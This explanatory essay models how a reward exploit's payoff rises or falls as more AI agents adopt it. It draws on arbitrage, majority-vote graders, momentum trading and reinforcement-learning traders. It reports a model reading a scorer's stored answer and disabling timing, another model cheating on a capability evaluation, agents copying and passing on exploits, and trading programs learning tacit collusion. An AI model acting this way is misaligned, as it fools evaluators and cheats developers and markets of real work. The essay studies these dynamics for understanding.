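# Reward exploits that pay more, or less, as more AI agents use them

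## How an exploit's payoff can depend on how many agents use it

AI developers train and test their systems with scores, and a system can sometimes get a high score without doing the work the developer intended. Researchers call this reward hacking and have mostly studied it in one system at a time. But the same test or judge may score many AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little human direction), and a loophole's value may then fall, stay the same or grow as more of them find it. Markets and votes show how the value can move in either direction.

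Arbitrage is buying something in one market while selling the same thing, or nearly the same thing, at a higher price in another. It becomes less profitable as more traders do it, because their buying raises the lower price and their selling reduces the higher one. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one selling for DM240,000 in London and the other for DM245,000 in Frankfurt. If a trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, and both prices then meet at DM242,500, the trader collects DM2,500 from each exchange. A later trader may find a gap of only DM500, or one too small to cover the fees. The article's main point is that real arbitrage needs more capital and carries more risk than this example. Prediction markets have similar gaps. On the betting site Polymarket, a trader can buy a claim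 on every possible outcome of an event, and exactly one will pay out, at a fixed value of 1. A full set bought for 0.97 therefore guarantees a profit of 0.03 before fees. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) estimated that traders had made about $1.12 million from gaps of this kind, and found that the gaps were rarer and closed sooner where the site let traders cash them in immediately.

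When a grader rewards agreement with a majority, by contrast, each agent who adopts an exploit can raise its expected payoff for the others. For example, a grader with no answer key might pick three other agents at random and give an agent a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority of those three, and 0 otherwise. Honest agents work the problem out and all get it right, while the rest skip the work and write 0, which is wrong. If one agent in five writes 0, the zeros hold a majority on only about 10% of panels, so writing 0 earns an average reward of about 0.1. If four in five write 0, the zeros hold a majority on about 90% of panels, so writing 0 earns about 0.9 on average and a correct answer usually earns nothing.

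The market and the panel are both shared evaluators, meaning tests, judges, markets, voter pools or inspectors whose verdicts determine the reward of many agents. A reward exploit, or reward hack, is a way of earning reward from an evaluator without doing what the evaluator's owner meant to reward. Arbitrage fits that definition badly, since a market arguably ought to pay people who bring prices into line, but it is included here because its payoff depends on how many agents use it.

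*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a clear case of an exploit by a language model. The task asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system computed the correct result and compared o3's result with it. o3's program searched the running scorer for the finished answer and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The definition doesn't depend on that admission, though. The US standards agency NIST argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, whatever the model did or didn't understand.

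### The exploit premium and the replicator equation

Let x be the share of agents that use the exploit, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The exploit premium, D(x), is what an agent earns by exploiting minus what it earns by honest work when that share is x. Both earnings are net of downsides, including the effort of honest work and the risk of a penalty for cheating. In the panel example, ignoring effort, D(0.2) is about −0.8 and D(0.8) is about +0.8.

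The usual formal description of reward hacking leaves out x. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the reward as a function of the prompt and the model's output, and compares it with the value the developers wanted from that output. In this description, an answer earns the same reward however many other agents gave it. That is correct for a fixed test with an answer key, but not for the panel of three, where the same answer to the same question can earn nothing in one population and full marks in another.

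Getting from the premium to the eventual number of exploiters takes a rule for how agents switch. The standard one is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory: a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give it for any number of strategies, and with two it becomes very short. Let E be the payoff to exploiting and H the payoff to honest work. The average payoff is xE + (1 − x)H. Subtract that from E and what remains is (1 − x)(E − H), or (1 − x)D(x). Multiply by the exploit's present share, x, and the result is

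dx/dt = x(1 − x)D(x).

The left side of the equation is the rate at which the exploiting share, x, changes. The right side includes the factor x because agents pick up the exploit from agents who already have it. At x = 0 the exploit can't spread, however well it would pay, because the equation leaves out invention. The factor 1 − x is the share of agents who are still honest and could switch, so growth slows as they run out. The product x(1 − x) is never negative and peaks at one quarter, when half the agents exploit. The direction of change therefore depends only on D(x). The exploiting share grows where D(x) is positive, shrinks where it is negative and stays constant where it is zero.

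In biology, the replicator equation describes types that leave offspring in proportion to their payoff. Traulsen and Hauert also give it a cultural reading, in which individuals imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, has at least the same bias towards high payoffs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the equation to three types of language-model agent, all running on Kimi-K2, using each type's average payoff against each other type and equal starting shares. In one game, the Coin Game, a single type came to dominate. The paper measured the payoffs in actual play but calculated the takeover from them, so no agent actually switched type.

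For AI agents, the equation probably predicts the direction of change better than its timing, because it assumes a very large population and no random effects. Other switching rules exist, such as "best reply", under which agents switch directly to whichever option currently has the highest payoff, even if no one is using it yet. These rules produce different paths, but agents still move to the exploit only when its premium is positive and leave it only when the premium is negative.

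### Four premiums and where they lead

The table gives the premium at several shares for four made-up exploits. The units are arbitrary.

| D(x) | x = 0 | x = 0.2 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.7 | x = 1 | Final share of exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 − 10x | 4 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 0.4 |
| 6 − 4x | 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| −2 + 10x | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 from below 0.2, 1 from above it |

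If the premium for exploiting is D = 4 − 10x, where x is the share of agents who exploit, a few early users do well and others join them until the premium reaches zero at x = 0.4. If the share rises further, to 0.7 for example, each exploiting agent earns 3 less than it would from honest work, and some switch back. The share settles at 0.4 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, although agents who all react at once to the same stale information could overshoot and swing around 0.4 for a while. This exploit is self-correcting, meaning that its premium falls as x rises and reaches zero before everyone uses it. The term can mislead, because two in five agents keep cheating indefinitely and earn exactly what the honest agents earn.

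With D = 6 − 4x, the premium also falls as x rises, from 6 when no one exploits to 2 when everyone does. It would reach zero only at x = 1.5, and a share can't exceed 1. Even the last honest agent would earn 2 more by exploiting, so under the equation the whole population ends up using the exploit. Someone who saw only that each new user earned less than the one before might well expect the exploiting to stop on its own.

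An exploit is neutral here if its premium D does not depend on x, as when D = 3 at every x. With that premium, the exploit spreads along an S-shaped curve, going from 1% of agents to 99% in about three units of time. Traulsen and Hauert use "neutral" differently, as biologists do, for strategies with equal payoffs, where D is zero at every share and selection favours neither. A neutral exploit in the sense used here can have a very large premium.

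With D = −2 + 10x, a lone inventor of the exploit earns 2 less than an honest agent and soon gives it up. A group of 10% earns 1 less and also gives it up. At 30% the premium is +1 and rising, and the exploit spreads to everybody. An exploit like this, whose premium rises with x, is self-reinforcing. Its tipping share, above which it earns more than honest behavior, is 0.2. The population can also stay at exactly 0.2, but any small change in the share then grows until either everyone or no one uses the exploit. The panel of three behaves this way, with a tipping share of one half if both answers take the same effort.

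A falling premium is not enough for self-correction. The slope of D shows whether each new user reduces the exploit's premium for the others, but D must also fall to zero for the exploit to stop spreading. Similarly, a rising premium does not guarantee a tipping share. D = 1 + 3x rises but is positive from the start, so the exploit spreads from the first user. D = −5 + 3x also rises but stays negative at every share x, so using the exploit is always worse than not using it.

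Level and slope also determine what a penalty can achieve. Suppose the evaluator's owner adds a fine that lowers every exploiter's expected payoff by 2.5, however many agents exploit. The exploit with D = 4 − 10x now settles at 15% of agents instead of 40%, and the one with D = 6 − 4x settles at 87.5% instead of 100%. For D = −2 + 10x, the tipping share rises from 20% to 45%. This better protects an honest population, but it doesn't change a population in which everyone already exploits. The exploit with D = 3 still reaches everyone, but more slowly, because its premium drops to 0.5. A fine of 3.5 would eliminate it.

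### The same distinction in economics and biology

*Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (journal version 1985), set out the terms economists use for this slope. When one firm competes more aggressively, by cutting its price or selling more, it can change the extra profit its rivals would make from competing more aggressively too. If that extra profit falls, the firms' products are strategic substitutes; if it rises, they are strategic complements. For an agent choosing between an exploit and honest work, the extra profit from exploiting is D(x), so exploiters are strategic substitutes for one another if D is falling and complements if it is rising. Bulow and his coauthors also caution that competition in prices and competition in quantities can each produce either pattern, depending on how demand behaves. Similarly, knowing that an evaluator is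 "a market" or "a vote" probably isn't enough to determine whether D rises or falls without working out the payoffs.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, make a point close to the one about levels. They ask when an economy can get stuck in a slump although a better state is available, which requires more than one stable outcome. Strategic complements, where each agent's best level of effort rises with everyone else's, are necessary for this but not sufficient. In their model, each agent's best effort must at some point rise at least one for one with everyone else's. If it rises by less than that everywhere, there is only one outcome, much as with D = 1 + 3x.

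Biologists call it negative frequency dependence when a type's fitness falls as the type becomes more common, and positive frequency dependence when it rises. The classic negative case is Ronald Fisher's account of the sex ratio, retold in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*. Parents who produce the rarer sex have an advantage, which disappears as that sex becomes common. According to *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, negative frequency dependence preserves variety within a population, while positive frequency dependence lets the locally common type take over. But as the 6 − 4x example shows, negative frequency dependence doesn't always preserve variety, because a type whose fitness declines as it spreads will still displace its rival if its advantage never falls to zero.

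*Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* makes the related criticism that biologists often confuse a type's share of the population with its absolute numbers. A type can suffer from its own crowding yet gain nothing from being rare, because a rare type may also be crowded by its more common competitors. The same confusion can arise when agents share an evaluator. Ten exploiters among a hundred agents and a thousand among ten thousand are both 10% of the population, so they have the same weight in a vote. But an inspector who can examine twenty cases a day could check all ten exploiters in the first group and only a small fraction of the thousand in the second. D(x) is therefore an adequate description only while the number of agents stays fixed or the evaluator's capacity grows with it.

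### Payoff, harm and speed

The premium D(x) measures what users gain from the exploit, not how much damage it does or how fast it will spread.

An exploit can do the most harm to the evaluator's owner when its premium is smallest. Under D = 6 − 4x, each exploiter gains least when everyone exploits, which is also when the owner gets no honest work. Harm can also be serious when only one agent uses an exploit. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a task takes humans if the model can complete it half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Arbitrage, by contrast, usually helps others, because traders who close a price gap leave the market's other users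 with better prices.

Other agents can lose as well. NIST points out that loopholes in a test in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. Cooper and John call an effect of this kind, where one player's action changes the payoffs of others, a spillover. They distinguish it from strategic complements and substitutes, and the distinction matters because an exploit can lower every agent's reward without giving any of them a reason to stop. Suppose an owner who has lost faith in a test cuts every agent's reward by the same amount. Exploiters and honest agents are all worse off, but D(x), the difference between their payoffs, stays the same.

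How quickly an exploit spreads or dies out depends on how often agents compare payoffs and switch. If they switch twice as fast, the right side of the replicator equation doubles, and the population reaches the same end state in half the time. This holds only if agents copy whatever has the higher payoff, and language models don't always do that. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found agents copying a cheat they had seen a reviewer reject, and Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, observed exploits passing between agents through shared code and memory. Such copying matters most near a tipping share. It could carry the exploit with D = −2 + 10x past 20% of agents even though D is negative below that share, and the exploit would then keep spreading because D is positive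 above it. With D = 4 − 10x, the same burst of copying might push the share above 40%, but the share would fall back once the copying stopped, because D is negative above 40%.

### Earlier work on many agents

David Manheim raised the multi-agent versions of reward hacking early, in a paper that he first posted in 2018. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that safety researchers were neglecting them and listed five:

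- Accidental steering, where several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two price-setting bots on Amazon once bid an unremarkable biology book up to tens of millions of dollars.
- Coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend on chasing grants what they could have spent on research.
- Adversarial optimization, where an opponent understands the victim's model of the world well enough to steer it into the cases it handles worst.
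- Input spoofing and filtering, where an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake product reviews are the everyday version.
- Goal co-option, where an opponent gets control of the machinery that the victim runs on and can, for instance, rewrite its reward function.

One of Manheim's toy models of accidental steering comes close to a tipping share. Each agent can move a metric a little, and none can push it past a threshold alone, but their combined pushes do. Beyond that point, optimizing the metric further harms the agents' own goals. However, the threshold concerns harm, and Manheim doesn't ask whether an exploit becomes more or less rewarding as other agents adopt it. He sorts failures by how agents misjudge one another and the systems they share.

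Most research since then has studied one agent at a time. Hu and colleagues write that earlier work "largely treated reward hacking as a single-agent failure", and Vaid makes the same observation. Testing one agent among honest ones measures only the premium D(0), which is enough for a neutral exploit. For 4 − 10x and 6 − 4x, the test gives 4 and 6, but a developer couldn't tell from those figures that the first exploit stops spreading at 40% of agents while the second spreads to all of them. For −2 + 10x, it gives −2, and a developer would reasonably conclude that the exploit wasn't worth using. That would be true until a fifth of the agents had adopted it for some other reason.

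## Trading strategies that fade when copied and those that feed on followers

Two popular stock-market strategies fare very differently when other traders copy them. A value investor estimates what a share is worth and buys it if the price is lower. When other value investors buy the same share, they close the gap that made it worth buying. A momentum investor buys shares that have risen over the past year and sells those that have fallen, without estimating what any of them is worth. Other momentum investors make the rise look stronger, which may attract still more of them for a time. Here, the premium D(x) compares using a trading strategy with not using it.

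### How buying closes a price gap

Suppose a share will pay exactly 100 at the end of the month and costs 90 today. A trader can discover this through research that costs 2 for every share bought. The first buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer, and the next has to pay the higher price that the remaining sellers want. Dealers who notice steady buying also raise their prices, because the buyers may know something. Now suppose there are 1,000 traders, that each one who does the research and buys raises the price by 0.02, and that all buyers pay the final price. If a share x of the traders does this, the price is 90 + 20x, and each buyer's gain per share over a trader who stays out is

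D(x) = 100 − (90 + 20x) − 2 = 8 − 20x.

The premium reaches zero at x = 0.4, when the price is 98. The remaining gap of 2 just covers the cost of research, so no more traders have a reason to join. The strategy is therefore self-correcting, but only if there are enough traders. With only 300, the price would stop at 96 even if everyone bought, and each would still earn 2 after costs.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect everything informed traders know if information costs money. If prices did, those traders would earn nothing from their research and would stop paying for it. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information and someone could profit by starting, so neither state can last.

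In their model, the return on a risky asset has one part that a trader can learn by paying a cost c and another that nobody can foresee. Traders who don't pay can still look at the price. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or only that little of the asset is for sale, and uninformed traders can't tell which. As more traders pay, the advantage of being informed shrinks for two reasons. Informed trades move the price more, so the price gives away more of the information for free. There are also fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. Traders switch until both kinds do equally well, and at that point the price fails to reflect a fraction

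1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

of the learnable variation. Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unforeseeable part. With ac = 0.05 and n = 1, the price misses about 10.5% of what traders could learn. The figure shrinks towards zero as information gets cheaper.

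The formula doesn't include random variation in the asset's supply. More variation hides the informed traders better, which makes research more profitable and attracts just enough new informed traders to leave the price as informative as before. The formula holds only while some traders pay for information and others don't. If information is cheap enough, everyone buys it even though each new buyer reduces the advantage, as with D = 6 − 4x.

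### What happened to published strategies

Academic journals have published many recipes for picking stocks, and each publication date roughly marks when other traders could start copying the recipe. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 recipes from 80 studies. For each, they calculated the return from buying the 20% of stocks it ranked highest and selling the 20% it ranked lowest. The average return was 0.582% a month over the years the original studies covered. Compared with that figure, it was 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

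McLean and Pontiff use the middle period to separate luck from trading. Researchers who try enough recipes will find some that worked in the past by accident. Those recipes should stop working as soon as the original data end, on average 56 months before publication, but most traders can't copy a recipe until they have read about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% as the most that luck can explain, since a few traders will have seen an early draft and begun trading. The other 32 percentage points are their lower estimate of the effect of publication.

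Trading also became cheaper over the decades, which might have reduced the returns to every strategy, published or not. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each strategy's return with the average return of all the strategies in the same month, and still found a fall of about 53% after publication. Other evidence suggests that traders copied the strategies. After publication, trading volume rose in the relevant stocks, and so did short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less) of the stocks that followers of the strategies would avoid. A newly published strategy's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, as they would if the same traders were using several of them.

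Some evidence suggests that luck plays a larger role. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* tried to predict which published strategies would lose most of their risk-adjusted performance after the period covered by the original data. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences. Newer strategies lost more, which could be due to either faster copying or researchers trying more recipes. The other important predictors were directly related to overfitting, in which researchers fit a recipe too closely to accidents in the old data. These results don't explain why returns should drop again at publication, but they suggest that a strategy's disappointing later record is weak evidence of copying on its own.

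McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that returns stayed the same after publication and the hypothesis that they vanished. The remaining returns were higher for strategies that involve risky or hard-to-trade stocks, which fits the example, where a gap of 2 stays open because closing it costs 2. Nobody counted the traders, so the data show the premium falling at about the time x probably rose, but they don't show D(x) itself.

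### Language models that read the news

Language models have given traders a new strategy of this kind. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, last revised October 2025) had GPT-4 label headlines about 4,123 US stocks as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the end of the model's training data, so it couldn't have memorised what happened next. Prices usually moved in the direction of GPT-4's label at once, before anyone could trade on it, and then drifted further the same way for a day or two. Buying the good-news stocks and selling the bad-news ones after overnight headlines earned an average of 0.34% a day from that drift, before trading costs.

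The profit shrank over the period, as measured by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return, usually net of the risk-free rate, by how much the return fluctuates. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. GPT-4 did the labelling throughout, so a switch to a weaker model can't explain the decline. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors had begun to use language models themselves and that their trades were removing the drift, but acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

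The timing only partly supports them. The biggest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT launched in November 2022. An earlier GPT-3.5 model was available from March of that year, and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply in 2022, but 2022 still seems early for so large an effect. The figure of 6.54 also covers just one quarter. Without it, the series falls from 3.68 to 1.22 over three periods, which is consistent with copying but gives few data points. The series ends in May 2024, and far more people use language models now.

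Trading costs probably limit how far such a decline can go. The strategy replaces almost its entire portfolio every day, and a cost of 0.2% for each purchase and later sale would have eliminated its profit over the whole period. Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that share prices drifted after bad news for small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade, but not for large ones.

### Momentum and the missing estimate of value

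Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman documented the momentum strategy in 1993, and in 2001 they reported that its returns had risen since their paper came out. McLean and Pontiff mention this as one of several contradictory findings that led them to study many strategies together.

A trader who believes a share is worth 100 stops buying when it reaches that price, but a momentum trader buys because the price has risen and has no such limit. Suppose good news has lifted the share from 80 to 90, and slower investors would take months to bring it to 100. Momentum traders see the rise and buy, which brings the price to 100 sooner and, up to that point, makes the market more accurate. But at 100 the share has gained 25%, so it looks more attractive to the next momentum trader than it did at 90. That trader's purchase pushes the price above 100, and the larger gain attracts another.

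In *Comomentum*, Lou and Polk (2022) call momentum a positive-feedback strategy because traders buy more of a share when its past return is higher, and their buying adds to that return. A rise caused by other momentum traders looks the same as one caused by news, so any one trader will find it difficult, if not impossible, to judge how much money has already gone into the strategy.

Researchers have the same difficulty, so Lou and Polk inferred the size of the crowd from its effect on prices. At the end of each month, they ranked US stocks by their return over the previous year, leaving out the latest month, and took the top and bottom tenths. They removed the movements that each stock shared with its industry, with the market as a whole, and with companies of similar size or valuation. They then measured how closely each stock had moved with the others in its tenth, week by week over the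 past year. After these adjustments, a steelmaker and a software company in the top tenth have little reason to rise in the same week unless many traders are buying the whole tenth at once. Lou and Polk call the average of these correlations comomentum.

Between 1965 and 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. It was high during the technology boom and tended to be higher after periods when hedge funds managed more money and institutions owned more of the winning stocks. Lou and Polk sorted the months into five groups by comomentum, after adjusting for recent market returns and volatility, and tracked a portfolio that bought the winners and sold the losers. The table gives the portfolio's average monthly return.

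| Period | Least crowded fifth of months | Most crowded fifth of months | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year used for the ranking | 8.50% | 11.09% | +2.59 |
| First year afterwards | 0.88% | −0.18% | −1.06 |
| Second year afterwards | 0.24% | −0.84% | −1.08 |
| Third and fourth years | 0.08% | 0.07% | −0.01 |

The difference adds up to 12.7% over the first year. In the second year, the crowded portfolio loses a further 13% relative to uncrowded periods, which leaves it more than 25 percentage points behind. Most of the first-year shortfall is missed profit, but in the second year the portfolio lost about 10% outright. In the first three months after a crowded period, it also lost over 1% on 22.5% of days, compared with 8.4% after an uncrowded one.

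Nobody could have earned the returns in the table's first row by following the strategy, because traders learn which stocks are winners only at the end of that year. The row shows that prices had already moved further apart when the trade was crowded. The later losses roughly cancelled that extra movement, as one would expect if the crowd had pushed prices past the companies' value and prices had then come back.

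Lou and Polk ran three placebo tests, which look for the effect where crowding couldn't have caused it:

- They repeated the analysis for 1927 to 1964, when institutions held less than 5% of shares for most of the period and few professionals traded in this way. Comomentum predicted nothing.
- They split the stocks after 1980 by how much of each company institutions owned. Where institutions owned a lot, returns over the two years after crowded periods were 1.42 percentage points a month lower than after uncrowded ones. Where they owned little, the difference was 0.54 points and not statistically significant.
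- They kept the same winning and losing stocks but measured the correlations a year earlier, before the ranking period. These older correlations had no extra predictive power, which makes it less likely that the stocks simply had something else in common.

The main result also holds without the technology bubble and without the crash of 2008–2009. Lou and Polk also considered whether crowding might be a symptom of something else, with traders joining because momentum looks unusually promising. They predicted crowding from only the part of momentum's past returns that came from news about companies' cash flows, and this predicted crowding still came before stronger reversals. They concede that a future theory of risk might explain the pattern without mispricing. Such a theory would have to explain why traders increase their momentum bets just when those bets have lower expected returns and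 a higher risk of a crash.

The same kind of measurement gave the opposite result for value investing. When stocks that were cheap relative to their accounting value had been moving together unusually closely, the value strategy earned 1.17 percentage points a month more over the next two years than after periods when they hadn't. Lou and Polk explain that buying a cheap share makes it less cheap, so each purchase weakens the signal that prompted it. Value investors can therefore see how much of the opportunity is left, and they are most active when it is large. The returns are high because the opportunity was large to begin with, not because value investors profit from being copied. Each additional investor still makes the opportunity smaller.

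A third strategy, earnings momentum, helps show that the feedback matters more than the amount of trading. Traders buy shares of companies whose reported profits beat expectations. Their purchases can't change profits already reported, so trading doesn't strengthen or weaken the signal. Lou and Polk found no reversal after crowded periods for this strategy, with an estimated difference of −0.04 percentage points a month.

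Crowding can also reduce momentum profits through trading costs, without any reversal. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) compared the trades a momentum investor would make each day with actual orders in about 1,600 US stocks. Momentum could explain only 1–2% of the order flow, but its influence had been growing since 2012. Traders who want the same shares on the same day raise the price for one another, and Volpati and colleagues estimated that this cost had consumed nearly all the profit of a standard momentum strategy, though some less crowded versions were still profitable. Their estimate is rough because it depends on how they assume orders affect prices, but it suggests that even for momentum, part of the premium falls as x rises.

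### Why informed traders may ride a bubble

Momentum traders can push a share price too high because they don't know what the share is worth. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed that traders who do know may choose not to correct the price. In its model, over-optimistic investors keep a share price growing quickly after the company's value has stopped keeping up. Informed traders notice this one after another, and none knows whether they noticed early or late. The price collapses once enough of them have sold, or at some final date if too few ever do.

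An informed trader weighs further growth against the chance of a crash. Suppose the share gains 2% a month more than a safe investment, and a crash would cut its price by 20%. Holding for another month is worthwhile if the chance of a crash in that month is below about 10%. Early in the bubble the chance is much lower, because few traders know about the overpricing and those who do are also waiting. If traders learn of it at sufficiently different times, they never sell soon enough to burst the bubble, even after all of them know. The informed traders in this model together have enough money to correct the price at any time, whereas Shleifer and Vishny had explained persistent mispricing partly by arbitrageurs' limited capital.

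The price in the model falls only when enough traders sell, a threshold that resembles a tipping share. Abreu and Brunnermeier stress, however, that traders' decisions are not strategic complements throughout. Each trader wants the others to hold on while the price is growing, but wants to sell ahead of them just before it falls. Those who sell right before the crash earn the most, those who sell very early miss much of the growth, and those who wait too long lose everything the bubble had added. Only a limited share of traders can get out in time, so the exit somewhat resembles a race for a fixed prize.

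Abreu and Brunnermeier compare this with the behaviour of hedge funds in the internet bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that technology stocks were overpriced but kept holding them. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses, and explained, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." The manager of the Tiger fund had refused to buy such stocks, and that fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up with those of its rivals while the bubble lasted.

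### Early entrants, late entrants and a temporary premium

The next table shows why bubbles and crowded momentum trades may not be as self-reinforcing as they look to someone who has already bought. A share is worth 100 throughout. Several groups of equal size buy it one after another, each raising the price by 10, so the first group pays 105 on average, the second 115, and so on. The groups then sell in the same order, each lowering the price by 10.

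| Group | Average price paid | Gain if three groups buy | Gain if a fourth group follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | +20 | +30 |
| Second | 115 | 0 | +10 |
| Third | 125 | −20 | −10 |
| Fourth | 135 | – | −30 |

When the fourth group arrives, each of the three groups already in the trade gains 10. The new group loses 30, so the total gain is zero, as it was with three groups. In this example, more followers move money from late arrivals to early ones without raising the average gain. If the groups sold in the reverse order, each would break even. Real momentum traders can also profit from outsiders who react slowly to news, so their average gain need not be zero.

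The premium D(x) can't describe this fully, because traders at the same share x earn different amounts depending on when they joined. An early trader profits from later followers, and since x can't exceed 1, followers eventually run out. The panel of three that rewards majority answers has no such limit, because nothing later takes back the reward for a wrong answer that everyone gave. In a stock market, companies eventually report profits and pay dividends, which provide an outside check, meaning evidence about the right answer that doesn't depend on what the judged agents produce. Lou and Polk's results suggest that this check can take up to two years to undo the effect of a crowd.

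Crowding may not raise momentum profits even temporarily. Lou and Polk say that their account makes no clear prediction about short-run profits, which might rise as prices go from too low to too high. In their formal model, a larger crowd raises short-run profits if momentum traders are fairly cautious and lowers them if they are bold. In the data, the standard strategy did not earn more in the month after a crowded period. A faster version that ranks stocks on six months of returns earned 2.21% in that month, so a fast trader could still profit in a crowd. But Lou and Polk don't compare this return with the one for uncrowded periods, so we can't tell whether crowding increased it.

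A crowded momentum trade doesn't reinforce itself lastingly, though finance may have other strategies that do, such as banks expecting a bailout only if many of them fail together. Still, a strategy can attract followers for years even though many of them will lose money. Lou and Polk found that strong momentum returns in one year predicted more crowding in the next. Traders were apparently copying the strategy because it had paid well, as the replicator equation assumes, but some of that payoff may have come from the copying.

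How long an evaluator waits before rewarding results therefore matters a great deal. A fund manager paid on this quarter's results has good reason to join a bubble that will burst next year, and the fate of the Tiger fund suggests that staying out can be just as risky for a career. An AI agent would presumably have the same incentive if its training rewarded quick profits and ended before the reversal, since it could not distinguish a temporary premium from a permanent one.

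### AI traders that learn to hold back

AI traders can also keep their profits high by competing less aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders receive private information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are random, and investors who ignore the latest news and buy when the price looks low. A dealer sets the price after seeing the total orders. The asset's value becomes known at the end of each round, and the next round uses a new asset.

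The informed traders were programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. It often acts at random at first, then increasingly picks the action with the best record. The programs received the current asset's value and the previous round's price and value, but they had no information about their rivals and could not communicate.

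If each informed trader maximised its own profit in every round, all of them would trade heavily on their information and compete much of the profit away, as the buyers do in the 8 − 20x example. A cartel would trade less, so the price would move less and each trade would earn more. The programs learned to trade less heavily than competitors would, and their profits stayed above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues call this collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection concerns the word, and perhaps the law, more than the profits. The definition of a reward exploit does not require intent. The market pays informed traders for bringing their information into the price, and these programs earned more by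 holding some of it back.

A program that deviates from a collusive outcome gains in that round by definition, because Dou and colleagues count an outcome as collusive only if each trader could earn more in the round by deviating, at the others' expense. Whether it would gain over many rounds depends on how the programs came to hold back, which happened in two different ways in the simulations.

The first route requires prices that reveal what the informed traders did, which happens when there is little random trading and investors who ignore the news make up much of the market. The programs then learned to trade gently after the price had responded moderately to the asset's value in the previous round, and heavily after it had responded strongly. If one program trades heavily, the price moves sharply and the rest start trading heavily too, which works as a punishment. Suppose, for illustration,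 that trading gently earns each program 10 a round, trading heavily while the others trade gently earns 14 once, and the punishment then reduces earnings to 8 for five rounds. The program that trades heavily gains 4 and loses 10. If random trading hid three out of four such deviations, the expected loss would be only 2.5, and trading heavily would be profitable.

The programs reached this outcome by way of a self-correcting strategy, heavy trading. It was very profitable early on, when rivals were still acting at random. Once all the programs traded heavily, it became much less profitable, and the value recorded for it in their tables fell. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learned that gentle trading did better after a moderate price response. As more of them traded gently, moderate responses became more common, so gentle trading was the best choice more often.

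This collusion comes closer to lasting self-reinforcement than a crowded momentum trade does. Holding back is profitable only while the others also hold back. It probably needs nearly all the informed traders to cooperate, since one heavy trader can set off the punishment. Revealing the asset's true value in every round doesn't end the collusion either. Momentum traders lose when the price returns to the value they had pushed it away from, but the colluding programs profit because the price reflects too little of what they know, and they keep that profit after the value is revealed.

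The second route to collusion works even when a large volume of random trading makes prices uninformative and the threat of punishment breaks down. The programs hold back because they underestimate how well heavy trading would pay. After some bad luck with heavy trading, a program rates it poorly and stops trying it, so it never discovers that the rating is too low. When good luck makes an action look better than it is, the program keeps using it and soon corrects the rating. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the first route.

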